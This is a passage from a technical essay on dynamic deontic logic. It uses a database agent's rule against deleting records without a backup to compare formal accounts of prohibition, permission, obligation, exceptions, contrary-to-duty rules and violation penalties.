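The readings matter most if the designer writes the original rule as F(if ¬b then delete) and requires it in every state. If the alternative is failure, the formula is equivalent to ¬b → F(delete), which protects records that have no backup, as the designer intended. If the alternative is idling, the formula also requires b → V, so every state with a backup must be a violation. If the alternative is any single step, the formula requires every step from a state with a backup to end in a violation, which again means putting V in s2 and s3.

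Even the equivalence for failure relies on vacuous prohibition. If the designer uses F′ instead, F′(if ¬b then delete) is equivalent to ¬b ∧ F′(delete), which is false wherever there is a backup and so cannot serve as a rule for all states. Keeping the condition outside F avoids these complications.

### Exceptions in the precondition

Few rules about customer records are without exceptions. Suppose the company decides that the agent may delete a record without a backup if the customer asked for the deletion. The designer adds an atom c for "the customer has asked" and narrows the norm precondition:

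(¬b ∧ ¬c) → [delete]V

The model now needs eight states, because each of the original four comes in a version with c and a version without it. Besides changing the rule, the designer has to change the marking so that V is true when ¬r ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c is true. The new formula no longer requires deletion on request to end in a violation, but still allows that outcome. If V remained true wherever both record and backup are missing, deletion would still be forbidden after the customer has asked.

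The new marking relies on c staying true after the deletion. It also loses track of a violation if the customer makes the request after an unauthorised deletion, because V then becomes false. Marking the transition instead of the state avoids this, since the mark then depends on whether the customer had asked when the agent acted.

Exceptions can have exceptions. A court may order the company to keep a record whatever the customer wants. With h for "there is a court order", the precondition becomes ¬b ∧ (¬c ∨ h), the model grows to sixteen states, and the designer has to revise V again. If test records are also exempt, the formula changes again. Each revision is easy, but the designer has to work out how each new exception interacts with all the old ones.

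The exception also causes difficulty for an agent that does not know which state it is in. In a complete state, c is either true or false, but an agent may know only that there is no backup and have no information about a request. From ¬b and the rule (¬b ∧ ¬c) → F(delete), it cannot conclude that deletion is forbidden, because the customer might have asked for it. Before the company introduced the exception, ¬b was enough. Now the agent must establish that there was no request, and that no other listed exception holds, before the prohibition affects its reasoning.

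A conditional prohibition also lets one infer from the absence of the prohibition that its condition is false. Areces and colleagues give the example of John, who is forbidden to drive if he has no licence. If John is not forbidden to drive, it follows in classical logic that he has a licence, which they find counterintuitive. The same inference could be dangerous in the database. If an operator tells the agent that deletion is not forbidden, the agent concludes from ¬b → F(delete) that a backup exists, although nobody has checked.

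Their remedy is intuitionistic logic, in which accepting a statement requires something like a proof of it. They give a model in which "John has a licence" has a third value, between true and false. In that model, the rule is true because "John has no licence" is false, and "John is not forbidden to drive" is also true. But "John has a licence" is not true, so it does not follow from them.

The intuitionistic remedy blocks only the step from "it is not the case that there is no backup" to "there is a backup". The agent can still reach the first conclusion. Blocking this step could help a designer who makes the agent wait for positive evidence of a backup before deleting, but it does not let the agent remain open-minded about whether a backup is missing.

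### Default rules

In everyday life, people apply a rule unless they have reason to think that an exception holds. Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, captures this with rules made up of a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. As *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) explains, if the prerequisite is true, one may draw the conclusion as long as the justification is consistent with what one currently believes. Such a rule is usually written prerequisite : justification / conclusion. In a "normal" default, the justification and the conclusion are the same.

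Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that new premises never invalidate an old conclusion. Default reasoning is not. Castro, Cassano and colleagues (2019), in *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning*, combined it with DAL, with self-driving cars in mind. In their example a car may drive on the road, P(drive), and there is a default that if driving is permitted, so is overtaking:

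P(drive) : P(overtake) / P(overtake)

Initially nothing rules out P(overtake), so the car's program infers by default that overtaking is permitted. By DAL's law for choices, "drive or overtake" is then permitted too. When the program is given the facts that the road is under construction and that overtaking is not permitted, P(overtake) becomes inconsistent with them, so the default no longer applies. The program withdraws both conclusions but keeps P(drive), which did not depend on the default.

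A similar default would suit the database agent:

¬b : F(delete) / F(delete)

The language of the 2019 paper has no atoms for facts such as ¬b, but Areces and colleagues have since added them to DAL, which makes the rule easy to write. An agent that knows there is no backup can conclude F(delete) without knowing whether the customer has asked. The designer states the exception separately, as c → ¬F(delete). If the agent then learns that the customer has asked, F(delete) becomes inconsistent with what it knows, and it withdraws the conclusion.

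With the exception stated separately, an agent that accepts F(delete) can reason backwards from c → ¬F(delete) to ¬c and conclude that the customer has not asked. To avoid this, the designer can put the exception into the justification, as in ¬b : F(delete) ∧ ¬c / F(delete). The agent then checks that ¬c is consistent with its beliefs without coming to believe ¬c. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, use a similar device for the Jewish rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, unless it is night. They leave the rule's premises unchanged and add "it is night" to an attached list of statements that must not follow from what the reasoner knows.

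Such a list solves the problem of silence, but the designer still has to edit it for each exception. Defeasible logic, a related system, lets the designer add separate rules and rank them. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) describes it as a natural way to represent exceptions, exceptions to exceptions, and so on. For the database the designer could write three rules, each of which normally holds:

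- If there is no backup, deletion is forbidden.
- If the customer has asked, deletion is not forbidden.
- If there is no backup and a court has ordered the company to keep the record, deletion is forbidden.

The designer ranks the rule about requests above the general rule, and the rule about court orders above the rule about requests. When there is no backup and the customer has asked for deletion, deletion is not forbidden. If the agent then learns of a court order, deletion is forbidden again. The designer could have added the rule about court orders later without changing the other two.

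Without a ranking, defaults can support incompatible conclusions. Suppose the agent knows that ¬b and c are both true, and has one normal default from ¬b to F(delete) and another from c to ¬F(delete). Applying either default blocks the other. The agent therefore reaches a different extension, or set of conclusions that no further default can enlarge, depending on which default it applies first. Starting with the first default gives an extension containing F(delete), and starting with the second gives one containing ¬F(delete).

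Castro and colleagues count a statement as a consequence if it belongs to at least one extension, which is called the credulous approach. Piazza and Sabatini defend this approach for norms, arguing that a sceptical reasoner would discard viable obligations too early. But it seems to grant permission too readily for an irreversible action such as deletion. A cautious designer could treat deletion as forbidden if any extension contains F(delete), and as allowed only if every extension contains ¬F(delete).

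Some sets of defaults have no extension in Reiter's system. The simplest example is a rule to accept p as long as ¬p is consistent with one's beliefs. Accepting p removes the rule's justification, and not accepting it leaves an applicable rule unapplied. Castro and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only normal defaults, which always have an extension and cannot introduce a contradiction. This restriction excludes the version with ¬c in the justification. Piazza and Sabatini can keep such rules because they use a variant by Witold Łukaszewicz, in which a reasoner may not apply a default if doing so would undermine the justification of any default in use, including the one being applied.

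All this applies to an agent with incomplete information. In the complete database model, the transitions and the marking already determine whether F(delete) is true, and a default cannot change the result. The designer can instead keep the strict rule (¬b ∧ ¬c) → [delete]V and apply a default to the fact that the agent is missing:

true : ¬c / ¬c

This default lets the agent assume that the customer has not asked until it learns otherwise. In s1, with no request on file, it assumes ¬c and the strict rule yields F(delete). When a request arrives, the agent drops the assumption and checks [delete]V in the version of s1 where c is true. Deleting there leads to a state where V is false, so deletion is not forbidden.

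## Permission and obligation derived from prohibition

An agent that finds that deletion is not forbidden has learned very little. For Meyer, Fα means that every way of doing α ends in a violation, so the absence of a prohibition means only that at least one way of doing α does not:

Pα = ¬Fα = ⟨α⟩¬V

This is weak permission. Strong permission is Segerberg's notion with ¬V in place of OK, and requires every way of doing α to avoid a violation. Write Sα for it:

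Sα = [α]¬V

The two notions obey different laws for compound actions. As with prohibition, the laws in PDeL have exceptions that come from its timing.

| Action | Weak permission | Strong permission |
|---|---|---|
| α;β | true exactly when ⟨α⟩Pβ | true exactly when [α]Sβ |
| α∪β | true exactly when Pα ∨ Pβ | true exactly when Sα ∧ Sβ |
| α&β | implies Pα ∧ Pβ | follows from Sα, and also from Sβ |

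The laws for choices and joint actions cause most of the trouble.

### Permission to do one thing or another

In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out the odd inference that if one ought to post a letter, then one ought to post it or burn it. The law for choices gives a similar result for weak permission, Pα → P(α∪β). In s1 the agent may back up the record, so P(back_up ∪ delete) is true, although deleting there always ends in a violation. The formula is harmless as a statement about the model. But if an operator told the agent "you may back up the record or delete it", the agent could reasonably take that as permission to do either, and delete the record.

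Meyer replies that the choice in PDeL is imposed, not free. Someone other than the agent picks the option, and the formula means only that the action could end without a violation. English also has this use. Ju and van Eijck contrast "you can use my pen or pencil", which gives permission to use the pen, with "you can use his pen or pencil", where the speaker may only be reporting that the owner allows one of the two, without knowing which.

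The designer cannot add the free-choice reading to weak permission as an extra law, because permitting one action would then permit every action. If P(α∪β) implied both Pα and Pβ, permission to back up would give permission to back up or delete, and hence permission to delete. Van der Meyden (1990) pointed out in *The Dynamic Logic of Permission* that legal information systems therefore need at least two notions of permission: one for free choice and one for the mere absence of prohibition.

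Strong permission supplies the free choice, so S(back_up ∪ delete) is false in s1 because S(delete) is false there. However, strong permission is vacuously true of impossible actions. The designer can fix this by requiring both weak and strong permission. Pα ∧ Sα is equivalent to ⟨α⟩true ∧ [α]¬V, so the action must be possible as well as safe.

However, part of the free choice law fails under the combined test. In s1, "back up or restore" passes because the agent can do at least one of the two and no available way of doing so ends in a violation. Restoring alone fails because there is no backup to restore from. A designer who wants to offer the agent a real choice has to test each option separately.

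The problem also arises without an "or". In *Contextual Permission*, Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa (1994) start from a permission to shoot a gun while aiming in the air. By the law for joint actions, weak permission to shoot and aim in the air together implies weak permission to shoot. This is Ross's inference, because shooting a gun is equivalent to shooting it while aiming in the air or shooting it while not aiming in the air. Reinterpreting "or" as an imposed choice doesn't block the inference when it is stated without "or", so they change the definition of permission from weak to strong.

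### From firing a gun to aiming at the president

Strong permission also has an awkward law, Sα → S(α&β). If one is strongly permitted to fire a gun, one is strongly permitted to fire it while aiming at the president, because every way of doing both is a way of firing the gun.

Redefining permission again would not help much. If a notion of permission obeys the free choice law and lets the designer replace an action with an equivalent description, then permission to fire a gun implies permission to fire it while aiming at the president, because firing the gun is equivalent to firing it while aiming at the president or firing it while not doing so, and free choice permits each. Broersen's later proposal defines permission separately from prohibition, with its own violation atom, but the inference remains. Anglberger accepts that the inference is valid under the open reading of actions, in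 which "fire" covers firing together with anything else, but objects that moral and legal discussion does not use that reading.

Given what S means, though, the inference is correct, and it is unlikely to license a shooting. Firing while aiming at the president would end in a violation, so S(fire) is false. The difficulty is that S is false of nearly every action. Dignum and colleagues note that a permitted action can almost always be combined with another that causes a violation, such as committing a murder. Suppose the database agent can erase the backup in the same step as it deletes the record. In s2 one way of deleting then leads to s4, so S(delete) is false, even though deletion by itself does no harm.

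Their diagnosis concerns ordinary language, though they admit to having done no linguistic research. A ban on opening the window applies whatever else one does at the same time. Permission to open the window does not seem to cover opening it while turning on the heater. So they keep the open reading for prohibitions and obligations, and give permissions a narrower one by means of a new operator. The expression only(α) means doing α and nothing else in that step. If the agent's simple actions were delete, erase and notify, "delete" would cover four possible steps:

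- delete
- delete and erase
- delete and notify
- delete, erase and notify

only(delete) covers just the first of them. S(only(delete)) is therefore true in s2. It still implies S(only(delete) & erase), but no step can consist of deleting alone and also include erasing. The agent has gained permission for something it cannot do.

By the definition in *Contextual Permission*, only(delete ∪ erase) covers deleting alone, erasing alone, and doing both at once. Doing both leads from s2 to s4, so only(delete ∪ erase) is not strongly permitted in s2. The expression only(delete) ∪ only(erase) excludes doing both, and it is strongly permitted in s2. "You may delete the record or erase the backup" could mean either, so a designer has to find out which is meant to translate it correctly.

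The new operator is usually too strict. An agent with permission only to delete may not notify the customer in the same step unless the designer adds a permission for that combination, and there may be a great many harmless combinations. Dignum and colleagues therefore attach a context to the action. α_C means doing α, possibly together with any actions from the set C. If C contains only deleting, delete_C is the same as only(delete), and if C contains every action, delete_C has the open reading. For example, someone can have permission to fire a gun in a context that includes chewing gum but excludes aiming at the president.

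They also define when a context is safe. Let Φ be a set of statements that includes ¬V and everything that follows from its members. C is safe for α in a state if, for every φ in Φ, [only(α)]φ and [α_C]φ have the same truth value there. The extra actions in C then don't change which statements in Φ are guaranteed after α, and S(only(α)) implies S(α_C). In s2, a context that allows notifying the customer is safe for deleting the record. A context that allows erasing the backup is not, because b is guaranteed after only(delete) but not after a step that may also erase the backup.

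One action can be a safe companion for another without the reverse being true. Suppose an agent may close the door, whether or not it also opens the window, but may open the window only if it also closes the door. Opening the window is then a safe companion for closing the door, but closing the door is not a safe companion for opening the window, because adding it changes whether the result is a violation.

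Contexts block the gun inference but require more modelling, because the designer has to know what each combination of actions does in each state to tell which companion actions are safe. Dignum and colleagues concede that the largest safe context is hard to find, and suggest that in practice one need only check whether a particular action belongs to it. That check is not quite enough for an agent that does several things at once, because two companion actions may each be safe on their own but harmful together.

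The journal version, *Free choice and contextually permitted actions* (1996), uses weak and strong permission side by side. A designer should probably do the same, because an action can be weakly permitted without being strongly permitted. For example, when the erase action is available, deletion in s2 is neither forbidden nor strongly permitted. Whether the agent goes ahead in such a case depends on whether it permits or denies by default.

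### Obligation as a ban on not doing

PDeL derives obligation from prohibition by forbidding the alternative:

Oα = F(not-α) = [not-α]V

An action is obligatory when every way of not doing it ends in a violation. In s4 the customer's data are gone, and the agent can either re-enter them or wait. Waiting leaves the agent in s4, where V is true, so O(re_enter) should hold. This obligation follows from the transitions and the designer's decision to mark s4 as a violation, without a separate rule about re-entering data. Duties that begin with a breach often need more than one violation atom, however.

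The agent is obliged to re-enter the data at once. If it waits one step, it has failed to do so in time and has the same obligation in the next step.

The laws for joint actions and choices are O(α&β) ↔ Oα ∧ Oβ and Oα ∨ Oβ → O(α∪β). The second is Ross's inference about the letter. In s4 it yields O(re_enter ∪ notify), which an agent could satisfy by notifying the customer and leaving the data missing. Ju and van Eijck's logic has the same theorem, and they do not regard it as a problem. It need not be a problem for an agent either, since O(re_enter) still holds and an agent that only notifies the customer violates it. But a program must not pick one of the derived obligations and treat meeting it as enough.

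### What counts as not doing something

All of this depends on what not-α means. The simplest account treats an action as a set of pairs of states and not-α as the set of all other pairs. Re-entering is the single pair (s4, s1), so not re-entering leads from s4 to s2, s3 and s4. O(re_enter) is false because V is false in s2 and s3, which the agent cannot reach from s4 in one step.

Sun and Dong, in *Stratified action negation, a logic about travel*, report Broersen's general objection to this account. It implies that "do α or don't do α" could take an agent to any state, but writing a paper or not writing one can't do that. Broersen's own account, in *Action negation and alternative reductions for dynamic deontic logics* (2004), takes the complement only within what the available actions can bring about. If that means single steps, an agent in s4 can reach s1 by re-entering or stay in s4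 by waiting. Removing the pair for re-entering, (s4, s1), leaves only waiting, which ends in a violation, so O(re_enter) is true.

Broersen's background, however, depends on which ways of combining actions the language includes. If it includes sequences, the agent can get from s4 to s2 by re-entering the data and then backing them up. Re-entering alone does not lead from s4 to s2, so the pair (s4, s2) now counts as a case of not re-entering, and O(re_enter) is false again. Ju and van Eijck object more generally that, on Broersen's account, doing α and then β can be a way of refraining from α. For the database, the designer has to restrict the background to single steps.

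Sun and Dong object instead that on Broersen's account "α or not-α" is the same action whatever α is, so permission "to be or not to be" is indistinguishable from permission "to kill or not to kill". They propose that not-α starts only from states where α is possible, and leads from there to every state that α does not lead to. This separates the two permissions, but it works badly for obligation. In s4, the only state where the agent can re-enter, not re-entering again includes the jumps to s2 and s3, so O(re_enter) is false. In the other three states re-entering is impossible, so not re-entering is impossible too, and O(re_enter) is vacuously true.

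Meyer's account works with names instead of pairs of states. In PDeL not-delete covers the courses of action whose first step does not include deleting. Equations extend this to compound actions:

| Expression | Equivalent to |
|---|---|
| not-(not-α) | α |
| not-(α∪β) | not-α & not-β |
| not-(α&β) | not-α ∪ not-β |
| not-(α;β) | not-α ∪ (α;not-β) |

The last equation means that an agent can fail at a sequence either by not doing its first part or by doing the first part and then not the second. It gives the law O(α;β) ↔ Oα ∧ [α]Oβ. In s4, for instance, re-entering is obligatory, but "re-enter and then back up" is not, because re-entering takes the agent to s1, where waiting instead of backing up causes no violation.

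Meyer's account agrees with Broersen's single-step version on the obligation to re-enter, since every step from s4 that does not include re-entering leaves the data missing. The two accounts differ when two actions have the same effect. Suppose the agent can instead import the lost data from an old archive, which also leads from s4 to s1. Importing avoids a violation without re-entering the data by hand. In Meyer's system, O(re_enter) is then false and O(re_enter ∪ import) is true, which seems right because the agent must do one or the other. On Broersen's account, (s4, s1) is a pair for re-entering, so it cannot also be a case of not re-entering. Importing therefore does not count as an alternative, and O(re_enter) remains true.

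Meyer grants that this may be controversial but gives it as one of two reasons for working with names, the other being the law for sequences. Ju and van Eijck count the same feature as a defect. Once PDeL has turned courses of action into pairs of states, one pair can belong to both α and not-α, so in some states an agent seems able to do α while refraining from it. However, only the results overlap. Re-entering and importing take the agent to the same state, but it does not follow that an agent can do one by doing the other.

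They also say that in PDeL one can be obliged to rescue the injured and then call an ambulance without being obliged to rescue the injured. This is mistaken for single-step actions, because O(rescue) follows from O(rescue;call) by Meyer's law for sequences.

### Refraining as doing something else

Ju and van Eijck base their own account on two principles. The first is that if doing α is doing something other than β, then doing β is doing something other than α. The second is that whatever an agent has done, it will always have done. For example, an agent that has backed up and then deleted has also backed up, so backing up alone cannot count as doing something other than backing up and then deleting. Waiting can count as doing something else, because an agent that started by waiting will never have started by backing up.

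In general, two sequences of simple actions differ in the required sense when neither is an initial segment of the other. Not-α then covers every sequence that differs from all the ways of doing α, including long ones such as waiting and then re-entering. This is why their definition of obligation, like their definition of prohibition, applies to the whole course of action and not just its end. Waiting and then re-entering takes the agent from s4 to s4 and then to s1, so it ends without a violation but passes through one in s4. Every other way of not re-entering also begins with a step that stays in s4, so O(re_enter) is true in s4.

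One of the two versions of not-α compares the names of actions. It requires finitely many simple actions, no two of which share a pair of states. The designer can then always write not-α using sequence, choice and repetition, so it needs no new symbol. The database meets both conditions until the designer adds the import action, which shares the pair (s4, s1) with re-entering.

The other version adds an operator for refraining and compares the sequences of states the agent passes through. Two actions may now share a pair of states, but importing and re-entering both produce the sequence s4, s1, so neither counts as doing something different from the other.

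| Account of not-α | O(re_enter) in s4 | The same, if the agent can also import |
|---|---|---|
| All other pairs of states | false | false |
| Broersen, single steps | true | true |
| Broersen, with sequences | false | false |
| Sun and Dong | false | false |
| Meyer | true | false |
| Ju and van Eijck, names | true | model not allowed |
| Ju and van Eijck, states | true | true |

Only Meyer's account gives the expected answer in both columns. A designer who needs not-α only for simple actions can get the same answers without PDeL's infinite courses of action by having not-α cover every one-step action available to the agent that does not include α.

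None of the accounts that make O(re_enter) true guarantees that an agent can do what it ought to do. Ju and van Eijck point out that in a state with no transitions, every simple action is obligatory, because the agent can do nothing else. The simple rule has the same consequence, and it also makes an action obligatory whenever the agent has no alternative to it, regardless of V. As with prohibitions, the designer should check separately that the alternatives exist.

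### Can whatever is obligatory also be permitted?

Suppose the agent loses the ability to re-enter data. In s4 it can then only wait, and waiting is forbidden. Re-entering is vacuously forbidden because it is impossible. Not re-entering is also forbidden, because the agent can only do so by waiting. Re-entering is therefore obligatory, even though it is both forbidden and impossible. Ju and van Eijck call a state awkward if every simple action in it ends badly.

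Standard deontic logic rules out such conflicts with an axiom, and the corresponding formula in dynamic logic is Oα → Pα. For a simple action, this formula fails only in states where every step the agent could take leads to a violation. Adding it to PDeL for simple actions therefore amounts to assuming that the agent always has some step that avoids a violation.

Anglberger showed in *Dynamic deontic logic and its paradoxes* (2008) that this reasonable assumption, together with the disputed theorem Fα → [α]Fβ, implies that no action anyone can perform is ever forbidden.

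Meyer replied that PDeL does not contain the disputed theorem, because the derivation leaves out the point at which PDeL checks V. Meyer calls this part of the system significance, and had shown in 1989 that leaving it out yields Fα → F(α;β). Meyer considers that formula tolerable only if "forbidden" is read so strictly that it bans anything that begins with the forbidden action.

Meyer is right about the disputed theorem, and the database model shows that Anglberger's conclusion does not follow without it. Every state has a step that avoids a violation (waiting in s1, s2 and s3, and re-entering in s4), so Oα → Pα is true for every simple action in every state. Yet deletion in s1 is both possible and forbidden.

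But the reply does not work if the axiom Oα → Pα also covers compound actions, as it does in Anglberger's formulation. The action "delete or don't delete" is always obligatory because an agent cannot fail to do it. As in Meyer's clock example, PDeL evaluates V for this choice before anything happens, so the choice is permitted only if V is already false. The axiom then requires V to be false in every state, and if no state is a violation, no possible action is forbidden. Anglberger's conclusion therefore holds for PDeL with the unrestricted axiom, though for a different reason. The designer can avoid it by adding the axiom for simple actions only.

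Ju and van Eijck avoid the disputed theorem in a different way. They accept that Fα implies F(α;β), because a course of action that has passed through a bad state has done so whatever comes next. They reject the step from F(α;β) to [α]Fβ. In s1, deleting the record and then re-entering it is forbidden, because doing so passes through s4. But once the agent is in s4, re-entering the record is not forbidden, because the state where an action starts does not count as part of the action.

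## Rules for what to do after a violation

The rule against deleting a record that has no backup doesn't cover what an agent should do after deleting one. The designer might therefore add "if you have deleted a record without a backup, re-enter it at once". This is a contrary-to-duty rule, a rule for what to do once someone has broken another rule. Legislation contains many such rules. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) identifies several in that law, some involving more than one party. For example, if a notified body (an organisation that assesses AI systems) neglects its duties, a further obligation arises involving the authority responsible for it.

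### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic cannot represent these rules properly. The example has four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let g mean "Jones goes" and t "Jones tells them". Sentence 1 is then Og and sentence 4 is ¬g. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares three ways of translating the other two:

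| | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 2 | O(g → t) | O(g → t) | g → Ot |
| Sentence 3 | ¬g → O¬t | O(¬g → ¬t) | ¬g → O¬t |
| Result | contradiction | sentence 3 follows from 1 | sentence 2 follows from 4 |

In the first attempt, Og and O(g → t) give Ot, while ¬g and ¬g → O¬t give O¬t. These contradict each other because standard deontic logic does not allow conflicting obligations. The second attempt makes sentence 3 redundant because g implies ¬g → ¬t, and in this logic whatever follows from something obligatory is obligatory too. The third makes sentence 2 redundant because g is false, and a conditional with a false first part is true.

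Adding dates to the English sentences does not help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives a version in which you promise to help a friend on Friday and ought to apologise on Saturday if you don't. Standard deontic logic has the same problem with this version because its O operator has no place for a date.

In *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum give each norm its own operator for obligations about situations. With □ for "in every state", the first three sentences become O1g, □(g → O2t) and □(¬g → O3¬t). Together with ¬g, they imply O3¬t, but they imply the duty to tell only inside another obligation, O1O2t. The formulas are consistent because the logic rules out conflicts only between obligations under the same operator.

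### After, during or before

For obligations about actions, the same paper distinguishes three versions of Chisholm's example by when the second duty falls. The easiest to translate is the one where it falls after the first action. If Jones should announce himself on arrival, the rules are:

- O(go)
- [go]O(tell)
- [not-go]O(not-tell)

The duty to tell holds in the states that Jones reaches by going, and the duty not to tell holds in the states he reaches by staying away, so no state has to contain both. The first two formulas are equivalent to O(go;tell) by PDeL's law for sequences. If Jones stays away, he reaches a violation state where telling is forbidden, as the English sentences suggest.

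The second duty can also apply during the first action. In a puzzle that James Forrester published in 1984, one must not murder, but anyone who does murder must do it gently. In standard deontic logic, if someone murders, they ought to murder gently. Murdering gently implies murdering, so they ought to murder, which contradicts the original prohibition. Hector-Neri Castañeda called this the deepest paradox of deontic logic because separating actions from propositions, as Castañeda's own system does, did not solve it. Meyer and colleagues think the difficulty arises because the murdering and the acting gently happen at the same time.

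PDeL avoids the contradiction but makes the second rule redundant. The rule amounts to F(murder & not-gentle), which already follows from F(murder) by the law for joint actions. A gentle murder and a brutal one both end in V, and the model doesn't distinguish them.

The remedy is to use labelled violation atoms, with a separate one for each norm. The definitions stay the same apart from the label, so Fkα = [α]Vk and Okα = [not-α]Vk. Forrester's rules become:

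- F1(murder)
- F2(murder & not-gentle)

Now neither implies the other. A brutal murder ends in a state where V1 and V2 are both true, while a gentle one need only make V1 true. Someone who murders nobody complies with both rules, so there is no obligation to murder.

Chisholm's example has the same form if Jones is supposed to tell the neighbours while he goes. The rules are then O1(go), F2(go & not-tell) and F3(tell & not-go). Meyer and colleagues find this pattern in overseas trade, where a seller hands goods to a carrier in exchange for a bill of lading, a document that proves ownership. The contract obliges the seller to hand over the goods. Handing them over without getting the bill breaks a second norm, and issuing the bill without getting the goods breaks a third.

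In Chisholm's original example, Jones should tell the neighbours before going. The suggested translation is:

- O1(go)
- F2(not-tell;go)
- F3(tell;not-go)

Meyer and colleagues admit that this is further from the English than they would like, and that a closer translation would need operators for reasoning backwards in time. The timing is also a problem, because O1(go) in PDeL requires Jones to go in the next step, which leaves no time to tell anyone first. Replacing it with [any]O1(go), where "any" means any single step, moves the duty to the second step.

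With that change, suppose Jones lets the first step pass without telling anyone. Going is now obligatory under norm 1 and forbidden under norm 2. Most people would say he should go anyway, but the labels only identify the norms he would break, without ranking them.

None of these translations includes sentence 4, "Jones does not go". Formulas of dynamic logic describe what would be true after an action, and Meyer concedes that they cannot express that someone actually performs it. Standard deontic logic needs sentence 4 to derive its contradiction, but adding it here would not cause one in the version where Jones tells the neighbours on arrival. If he stays away, he reaches a state where he must not tell them, and the duty to tell them never arises.

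Meyer and colleagues therefore leave the sentence out, because they say that what actually happens doesn't matter to the rules. That is reasonable for a designer, who has to write the rules before the agent acts. But a program that monitors the agent needs the missing fact, and has to get it from a log of the agent's actions or an atom that records them.

### A second violation atom for the database

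The designer's rule about re-entering the record has the same form as Jones's duty on arrival:

¬b → [delete]O(re_enter)

This formula is already true in the four-state model, since re-entering is obligatory in s4. But V is true in s4 both immediately after the deletion and after the agent has waited ten steps. An operator who sees only that V is true cannot tell whether the agent has only just deleted the record or has also neglected to re-enter it.

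Two labels can separate these breaches. Let V1 mean that the customer's data are gone, and V2 that the agent has failed to re-enter them at once:

- ¬b → [delete]V1
- V1 → [not-re_enter]V2

In the second formula, one norm takes effect when another is violated. Meyer and colleagues do the same in a library example, where failing to return a book within three weeks makes a violation atom true, which obliges the borrower to pay a $2 fine.

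The labels also require an extra state. If V2 were true in s4, the agent would break the repair rule by deleting the record, before it had any chance to re-enter it. If V2 were false there and waiting still led back to s4, the agent could wait forever without breaking the repair rule. The designer has to add a state s5, in which r and b have the same values as in s4 but V2 is true:

| State | r | b | V1 | V2 | Transitions from this state |
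|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s4 | false | false | true | false | re_enter to s1; wait to s5 |
| s5 | false | false | true | true | re_enter to s1; wait to s5 |

The other three states keep their transitions, and both violation atoms are false in them. An agent that deletes the record in s1 and re-enters the record at once passes through s4 but not s5, so it breaks only the rule against deletion. If it waits after deleting, it reaches s5 and has broken both rules.

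V1 is slightly broader than the designer's sentence. A disk failure that destroys the only copy also leads to s4, so the agent has to re-enter data it did not delete. The company may well want that. If it doesn't, the designer needs another atom for whether the agent caused the loss. The deletion norm also forbids waiting in s4, since V1 stays true, unless the designer judges the step as well as the state it leads to.

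### Which breach, by whom and when

When the agent in s5 re-enters the data, it returns to s1, where both violation atoms are false. If it then deletes the record again, it reaches s4 again, and nothing in the model shows that this is a second offence. If V1 stayed true forever, it would show that the first deletion had happened, but a second deletion could not change it.

Deadlines and punishments are also hard to express with labels. Requiring the repair at once takes only one extra state, but allowing three steps for it would take more states to count them. To penalise a deletion that the agent has since repaired, the company needs a record of both the deletion and the repair.

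Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, replace the violation atom with a more detailed formula. They write for designers of social simulations, in which simulated people have to react to one another's offences. In simplified notation, their formula is:

Viol(i, a, t₀, t₁, φ)

The violation atom means that agent a violated norm i at time t₁ by bringing about φ, which has counted as a violation since t₀. The underlying logic identifies actions by their results, as stit logic does, and arranges states in a tree. Each state has many possible futures but only one past, and its depth in the tree gives the time. Because the past cannot change, a violation remains on record in every later state. A program checks whether the violation is new by comparing t₁ with the present time.

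A separate version of the formula covers failures to act. It compares the number of deadlines passed with the number of times the agent has either done what was required or already incurred a violation. A tenant who pays two months' rent before the first deadline therefore commits no violation at either deadline. Two further formulas add the time of a repair or a punishment and use similar counts to match repairs and punishments to violations. If the database agent loses the same record twice, it now has two violations with different dates, and both stay logged after the first is repaired.

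Mellema and Dignum illustrate the system with littering in a plaza:

- While agent a is in the plaza, it must not litter. If it does, the repair is to pick the litter up.
- A violation of that norm activates another, which obliges a to pick up the litter before leaving. The punishment for failing to do so is a fine.
- The littering also obliges another agent, b, to call a out before b leaves the plaza.
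- If b says nothing, a third agent, c, has to call b out.

Since throwing a can on the ground counts as littering, the first norm also forbids it, and each can thrown is a new violation. An agent that picks up its can in time incurs no penalty. The last two norms are meta-norms, which require agents to respond to other agents' violations. They seem to need an endless series of further norms, each penalizing agents who fail to respond to violations of the previous one. Mellema and Dignum solve this by letting a violation of a meta-norm activate the same norm again.

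The extra detail has drawbacks. The definition allows only one deadline at a time for each norm, so a tenant in this system has no obligation to pay June's rent until they have paid May's or missed the deadline for it. An obligation to do two things by a deadline does not imply an obligation to do each of them. Mellema and Dignum also call their account of how an action causes a violation preliminary. They leave open whether the logic is decidable, meaning whether a program could always determine if a formula is valid. That is a serious gap for a designer who wants to check rules automatically. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026), which adds obligations to the situation calculus, another logic of action, leaves violations and the duties they trigger to future work.

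### Penalties and the choice between bad plans

Even a complete record of violations does not tell an agent what to do when every useful plan breaks some rule. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, give each violation a price. They start from a policy language that Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo designed in 2008, with strict rules, default rules and preferences between defaults. Every rule has a label, to which a designer can now attach a number of penalty points. For a self-driving car, one rule and its penalty are:

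- r6(L): obl(stop(L)) if pedestrians_are_crossing(L)
- penalty(r6(L), 3)

The car must stop at location L if pedestrians are crossing there, and it incurs three penalty points for each step in which it fails to. A Python translator turns the policy into an answer set program, which contains the conditions a plan must satisfy, and a solver searches for plans that satisfy them. The program adds points whenever a plan includes a forbidden action or omits an obligatory one, and an action that breaks two rules incurs both penalties.

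In the database, a three-point penalty for deleting without a backup would discourage the deletion but give the agent no reason to restore the data afterwards. The designer would still need a rule that requires re-entering lost data. If the agent received a one-point penalty for each step in which it failed to do so, its total penalty would grow the longer it waited.

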